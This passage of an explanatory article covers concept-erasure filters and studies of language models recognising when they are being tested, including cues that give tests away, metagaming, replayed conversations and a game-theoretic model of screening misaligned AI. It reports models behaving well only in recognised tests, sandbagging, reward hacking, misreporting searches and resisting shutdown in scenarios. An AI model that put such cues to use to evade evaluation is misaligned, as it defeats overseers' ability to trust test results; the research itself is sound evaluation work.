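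The researchers' alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages only within each diagnosis, much as Wen and colleagues' target-conditioned adversary hides only the excess information about the previous action. It raised the linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs to 0.865. Within each diagnosis, attackers scored 0.767, about the same as before.

If the concept is the observation's origin, a link between concept and task means that the proportions of right answers differ by origin, which is called label shift. Erasing the origin completely then forces the kind of errors that DANN makes under label shift.

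### Nonlinear erasure and its cost

Recent methods try to defeat nonlinear attackers as well. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) makes the distributions of features similar across groups and limits how many dimensions remain. Removing a few dimensions can make a concept much harder to recover, but strong erasure often requires removing many. Beyond a certain point, removing more dimensions hides little more of the concept and considerably hurts performance on the task.

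Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, penalise a statistic called HSIC, which they estimate from n examples as

HSIC = (1/n²) Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ.

The sum runs over all pairs of examples. Kᵢⱼ measures how similar the features of examples i and j are, and Lᵢⱼ measures how similar their sensitive attributes are. Both are adjusted to average zero. HSIC is large when examples with similar features tend to share the attribute. With suitable measures of similarity, its true value is zero only if the features and the attribute are independent.

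The researchers trained several kinds of nonlinear attacker and reported results for the most accurate one. Against the best earlier method in each test, its accuracy was still 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their own method, Obliviator, brought that accuracy close to chance.

With task labels, Obliviator removed race from tweets with little loss of accuracy on the task. Without them, the loss was more noticeable, and it grew when race and sentiment were more strongly linked in the sample. Developers who filter for deployment usually have no deployment labels, so their situation is closer to the one without task labels. Accuracy fell less with features from newer language models. In one test with task labels, removing gender from DeepSeek's features only mildly reduced accuracy at predicting professions.

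Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, add a decoder that reconstructs the original input x from the erased features z and the concept c. Training minimises

average of ‖x − decoder(z, c)‖² + λ HSIC(z, c).

If the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the concept c, then z keeps everything about the input except c. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of the rest of the content, and it doesn't show that training reaches either condition. The researchers report that their method balances erasure and usefulness better than Obliviator, even when only Obliviator had task labels.

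A filter that defeats today's attackers may still fail against others. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking all nonlinear attackers without destroying useful content is computationally intractable unless we know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the features could contain the concept in encrypted form.

### How capable the auditor has to be

An attacker used as an auditor should be able to detect anything that the agent could act on, which is also why Christiano wanted his distinguisher to match the actor. Suppose the auditor can run the policy on a filtered observation and answer "deployment" whenever the policy takes action A. If p(A) and q(A) are the probabilities of that action in training and deployment, and the test contains equal numbers from each, the auditor's accuracy is

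½ + ½[q(A) − p(A)].

If p(A) is larger, the auditor can reverse its answers. So if no auditor of this kind is more than 51% accurate, the probability of any action differs by at most two percentage points between training and deployment. For a network that makes a million decisions a day, that could still be 20,000 decisions a day. The limit also doesn't show whether the actions are right.

An auditor weaker than the agent gives no such limit. For example, a linear classifier may do no better than chance at telling training from deployment, while a policy with many layers computes the square of a feature and behaves differently in deployment. Besides sufficient size, the auditor also needs every input the agent receives, including its stored memory, and enough data to learn the relevant cues. Starting one auditor from a copy of the agent's weights gives it the cues the agent already uses.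 Even then, ordinary training may miss a cue that the agent could learn later, or one that requires a secret key to detect.

### A test procedure

The following procedure combines precautions from these studies:

1. Freeze the filter. Use separate data to fit it, to train the attackers and to run the final test. Keep all observations from one person or machine in the same part, as He and colleagues did with patients.
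2. Train new attackers from several random starting points. Include a linear classifier, neural networks of increasing size and a copy of the agent, and stop adding larger networks only when accuracy on validation data no longer rises. Choose the best attacker before using the final test data.
3. Run the same attackers on unfiltered observations, where they should find the difference, and on data with randomly shuffled origins, where they shouldn't.
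4. Report the chosen attacker's accuracy with a confidence interval. Near 50%, the 95% margin is about three percentage points for 1,000 independent cases and one point for 10,000. If many cases come from the same person, calculate the interval by resampling people.
5. Where labels are available, repeat the test among cases that have the same right answer.
6. Measure the task content separately.

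Average accuracy can hide a rare but perfect clue. Suppose 2% of deployment observations carry a mark that never occurs in training. An attacker that answers "deployment" only when it sees the mark is right about every training case and 2% of deployment cases, so its overall accuracy is 51%. A policy could behave well everywhere else and fail whenever the mark appears. Engineers should also check, on the held-out data, whether the attacker's most confident answers are nearly always right.

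The last step is necessary because a filter that replaced every observation with a row of asterisks would defeat every attacker. To measure how much useful information the filter removes, engineers can train new predictors on labelled deployment cases, once with the original observations and once with the filtered ones, and compare their accuracy on further labelled cases. They should again try predictors of several sizes. In the X-ray study, LEACE reduced a linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs by 0.176 but a small neural network's by only 0.021, so the filtered data still contained much of the content for a classifier able to use it. Engineers also need to test the policy itself on the same cases, because it may misread content that a newly trained predictor can use.

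## Language models that can tell tests from real use

When the agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, engineers can use the model itself as an auditor, often without further training. They can show it a *transcript*, the record of a conversation and any actions the model took, and ask whether the transcript came from a test or real use.

Developers rely on tests to decide whether to release a model, but a model that recognises tests could behave well in them and differently in deployment. Suppose it recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then only the other 10% provide evidence about its behaviour in deployment. Ruling out a 1% error rate would take about 3,000 error-free tests instead of 300, and the unrecognised tests would still have to be typical of real use.

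A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that it may behave badly because it infers that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It may deliberately do poorly on a test of its abilities, or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

### What gives a test away

Many safety tests simulate situations that are too dangerous or too rare to wait for. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one language model, the *auditor*, to set up a scenario, write the user's messages and make up the results of any software tools. The model under test, the *target*, responds, and a third model judges the transcript.

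Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish cues in the simulated environment from cues in the task itself. Environment cues come from imperfect simulation. Researchers at several organisations have found examples such as

- exam-style questions, or a request for a file called solution.py,
- code that looks too clean to belong to a real project,
- users who behave implausibly or put artificial pressure on the model,
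- tools that give inconsistent results, as when a model saves a file and the next listing leaves it out, and
- language implying that nobody is supervising the model.

Dates and names can be cues too. Test cases written for the pharmacy assistant in March would still show March dates in September, and a patient called Jane Doe is probably fictional.

Task cues come from what the scenario asks of the model. If a coding assistant learns that its developers are about to replace it, and it has the power to stop them, it has reason to suspect a test, however realistic the code looks. Developers can't remove that cue without also removing the behaviour they want to measure.

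### Recognition when asked

Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked nine models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as tests or real use. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for *agentic* transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task.

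Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and material. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each of 413 test transcripts and 333 deployment transcripts, then scored each transcript by the share of answers indicating that it came from a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newer models did better than its older ones, with AUROC rising from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI.

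These figures depend heavily on which transcripts are compared. Ordinary chats made up 76% of the test transcripts and 56% of the real ones, and the rest were agentic. A judge that ignored the content and labelled every chat a test and every agentic session real would therefore score 0.60.

How test-like a transcript seems to a model also depends on which model wrote it. In a separate experiment, all six models rated Claude Opus 4.5's real transcripts as the least test-like, and the writer's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. The wording of the question can reverse the answer. On two collections of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never gave the "test" answer when asked about the motivation for the task, but usually did when asked about the transcript's origin.

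Souly and colleagues isolated the environment cues by keeping the tasks the same. They took real tasks from the UK AI Security Institute's use of Claude Code, a coding assistant, and simulated them with an improved version of Petri. The models saw a real and a simulated transcript side by side and had to pick out the test. Most were right less than half the time, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Accuracy was much higher when the simulated scenario gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research.

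The low scores on ordinary tasks are encouraging, but they don't prove that the transcripts were alike, because a model that is reliably wrong has still detected a difference. All the real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas each judge generated the simulated transcripts it saw, so differences in style between models may also have affected the result.

### Saying so, and acting on it

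A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, though sometimes it does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to an unusual political conversation, "I think you're testing me" (Fortune, 2025). Such remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment.

In Souly and colleagues' sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for the Opus 4.5 preview were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. Mentioning a test doesn't necessarily mean a model firmly believed it was in one, since models often raised the possibility and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

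It is also hard to tell whether a model that doesn't mention being tested has recognized the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six models showed no sign of awareness in more than 93.9% of test samples. Yet a linear classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the models' internal activity. The classifier may have partly detected differences in subject or format, so its success doesn't show that the models had concluded they were being tested.

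Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured three things separately for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They asked a fresh copy of the model to classify each transcript, checked whether the model's reasoning had explicitly raised the possibility of an alignment test, and looked for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work. The table includes four of their six kinds of test. "Reward hacking" means exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task.

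| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

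When asked, the model identified nearly every test as a test, but its unprompted reasoning varied widely. In the reward-hacking tests, it reasoned about oversight or grading in three-quarters of cases but explicitly mentioned an alignment test in only about one in 80. A monitor that searched only for explicit mentions would miss most of that reasoning.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed safety-relevant behaviour by strengthening or suppressing the internal signals associated with this awareness. These experiments are better evidence than a correlation, which could arise because a strange scenario causes both the suspicion and the behaviour. They don't show how large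 the effect is in an ordinary test.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues' "replayed conversations" are a filter that draws test observations from deployment itself. The method has five steps:

1. Sample conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
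4. Estimate how often each kind will occur after release.
5. After release, repeat the measurements on real traffic and compare.

Replaying conversations keeps the users' actual messages and changes only the reply, unlike the text selection that language-model developers use to match a target collection. As the table shows, replayed conversations looked like tests about as rarely as real ones did. But in that comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue its predecessor's conversations, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that a change of writer can affect how real a transcript seems. They also found that regenerating the last few messages didn't remove the effect.

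Privacy limits what developers can replay. OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let it improve its models with their data, and software first removed account identifiers and other identifying information. OpenAI excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, business accounts, and traffic from outside software and from its coding tool, Codex. It also excluded conversations with attached files for technical reasons. About 1.3 million conversations remained, and the estimates apply best to that part of the traffic.

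These exclusions could remove the cases that matter. The pharmacy assistant receives a photograph with every request, so a rule against attachments could exclude all of its requests. Removing personal details can also change the right answer, for instance if a child's date of birth disappears from a question about a dose. If the software replaces a name with a placeholder, it adds a new cue.

Replaying conversations gave useful but uneven forecasts. For types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better on average than assuming each rate would match the previous model's.

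The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the live system. Without those, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Agentic work is harder to replay because the model's actions depend on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 of their own company's coding sessions. They gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool results and read-only access to network services. They then gave a discriminator a real and a simulated ending to the same session. It picked the simulated ending as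 the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected by chance. The discriminator was a language model following written instructions, so a classifier trained on the real and simulated sessions might still find a difference.

### Rewriting unrealistic scenarios

Replay can't test a situation that users haven't yet created. For invented scenarios, developers use a *realism judge*, a language model that estimates how plausible a scenario looks. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a judge that checks each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it and requests a rewrite if the message seems unrealistic. The team also edited the scenarios by hand, giving people and places specific, varied names, removing suggestions that nobody was watching, and making opportunities for misconduct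 subtler and moving them later.

On Claude models, the judge alone reduced how often the target said it was in a test by a median of 37.2%, the edits alone by 21.7% and the two together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so with both, a model that had mentioned a test in 20% of transcripts would still do so in about 10%. The effect on awareness that a model doesn't mention is unknown.

The changes also defeated part of the tests' purpose. Several targets took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because some of them missed or ignored the subtler opportunities. Their good behaviour in those transcripts shows little about what they would do if they noticed one. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* leaves the realism filter off by default. When it is on, the auditor's messages need a score of at least 0.6.

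Real materials can help more than rewriting. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), tool descriptions and code. They paired test transcripts with real ones and asked a judge which was more realistic. In five scenarios that tempted the target to tamper with a program's tests, the judge chose the test transcript 4.6% of the time with ordinary Petri and 32.8% of the time with the real materials.

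Sonnet 4.5, the target, didn't tamper significantly more or less often in the more realistic versions. This is only weak evidence that awareness is harmless, because the judge could still identify about two-thirds of the tests, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain of its situation.

Real materials did little to improve the realism of a scenario in which the target could prevent its own shutdown. The judge almost never found the scenario more realistic than a real transcript. After the scenario was rewritten, the judge found it more realistic 15.0% of the time, and adding the real materials to the rewritten version raised this only to 19.3%. The materials also didn't substantially improve the realism of invented user messages in ordinary chats.

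A realism judge can share the blind spots of the models it works with. In the main experiments, Sonnet 4.5 was auditor, target and judge. As judge, it could miss a cue that would still affect a later model. A judge could also approve unrealistic tests to keep them recognisable. Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes confidently classified real coding sessions as tests, and it rated real but harmful conversations as less realistic than harmless ones. A developer who discarded everything the judge rated unrealistic would lose some of the most important real cases.

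Filtering by what the target says has a similar weakness. Petri's auditor can go back and try a different approach if the target mentions a test. Souly and colleagues warn that this may select for conversations in which the target is aware of the test but the auditor doesn't notice. They therefore report the abandoned attempts as well as the final one.

### Training that teaches models to look for tests

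Developers can also try to keep models from learning to recognize tests. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. If some training environments reward a model for working out how it will be graded, developers could remove those environments or make their grading harder to exploit.

Finding the environments responsible may be difficult. In OpenAI's o3, metagaming emerged from training intended only to improve the model's abilities, so removing alignment tests from the training data would not have prevented it. Removing every graded task isn't practical, because this kind of training needs a score. If a model explicitly mentioned tests less often after some environments were removed, it might have stopped looking for tests or only stopped mentioning them. To tell which, developers would also have to repeat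 the direct questions and compare the model's behaviour.

### What uncertainty could achieve

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyse what a developer gains if an AI can't tell tests from deployment. In their model, the AI is either aligned or misaligned, and the developer knows only the probability π that it is misaligned. It chooses between a good and a bad action in each of N tests, and again if the developer deploys it. Only the choice in deployment affects the payoffs:

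| Outcome | Developer and aligned AI | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| No deployment | 0 | 0 |
| Good action in deployment | G | −1 |
| Bad action in deployment | −1 | R |

G and R are positive. The developer can't restrict the AI's options or punish it, and can only decide whether to deploy it.

If the AI knows when it is in a test, even a misaligned one behaves well until deployment, so the tests reveal nothing. Now suppose that tests look exactly like deployment and the AI has *imperfect recall*, meaning that it doesn't remember earlier rounds. A developer can arrange this by starting each round with a fresh copy. The AI must then take the good action with the same probability p every time. If the developer deploys it only after N good actions, a misaligned AI's expected payoff is

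pᴺ [R(1 − p) − p].

The first factor is its chance of passing every test, and the second is its average payoff in deployment. If it always takes the bad action, it never passes and gets 0. If it always takes the good action, it passes but gets −1. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives its best choice:

p = [N/(N + 1)] × [R/(R + 1)].

For R = 1, it takes the good action 25% of the time when there is one test. When there are ten, it does so in each test 45% of the time, but passes all ten only 0.04% of the time. Additional tests make it behave better in each one but are more likely to catch it overall, an effect Chen and colleagues call *screening*.

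The developer may do even better by *disciplining* a misaligned AI that values deployment highly. If R = 9, the AI gains from deployment if it takes the good action less than 90% of the time. If G = 1, the developer gains if the AI takes the good action more than half the time. The developer can therefore promise to deploy any AI that behaves well in slightly under 90% of a large number of tests. A misaligned AI will meet that standard, and after deployment it will take the bad action about 10% of the time.

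In the model, disciplining is better than perfect screening when R > 1/G. G is the benefit of a good action relative to the harm of a bad one, so it is tiny if the bad action would be a disaster. In that case, screening is the better aim unless R is enormous.

These results depend partly on whether the developer can make a binding promise. Without one, imperfect recall still allows screening, and the developer's expected payoff can approach (1 − π)G but never exceed it. An AI that remembers earlier rounds can also be uncertain whether it is being tested if the developer chooses the number of tests at random. But the developer must keep a promise to deploy at a point where a misaligned AI would certainly misbehave. Without that promise, tests are useless against an AI with a memory, because it knows that the last possible round can only be deployment.

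Chen and colleagues prove that screening can work even when tests differ from deployment, given enough tests, if every clue the AI might receive appears in tests with at least some fixed probability ε. This limits the density ratio of any clue to 1/ε, so a clue can be strong evidence of deployment but can't prove it. The number of tests needed can be very large. If a misaligned AI misbehaves only after a clue that appears in one test in a million, a thousand tests have about a 0.1% chance of including it.

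The model is also hard to apply to chatbots because its AI makes only one choice after deployment, while a chatbot may have millions of conversations. A chatbot that misbehaved in one conversation in 100,000 would have a 99% chance of passing a thousand tests, but would still misbehave about ten times in its first million conversations. If one success were enough for its purposes, it would have little reason to misbehave more often and run a greater risk of being caught in testing.

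Chen and colleagues add that suitable tasks must be possible to simulate convincingly and grade reliably, and must have real consequences only in deployment. A mathematical proof is easy to grade, but a long business project may be hard to grade and simulate. They also note that repeatedly running an AI with altered memories may be unethical if AI systems have welfare.

### Rare cases and changing use

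The situations developers most want to test have the fewest real examples. Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. Developers could sample riskier conversations and use weights to correct the estimate, but this works only if the old conversations can provoke the failure. They may not if the failure depends on an ability or tool the previous model lacked.

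Souly and colleagues point out that a model may reasonably suspect a test when it gets a high-stakes task that nobody yet gives to AI systems. The model may also suspect a test if the same task later occurs in deployment, and if it does, the earlier result would still be informative. Kissane and colleagues found some evidence that models mistake real use for a test. When they gave two Claude models real harmful requests from users, the models mentioned a possible test about 1% of the time. Developers can't count on later models making the same mistake, because those models might learn to tell tests from real use.

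Even an exact copy of last month's conversations can become outdated. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between models, though changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this. They also replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 released with users' consent. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Outside researchers can use WildChat without access to a company's private data, but most of its users were talking to much less capable models, and about different things.
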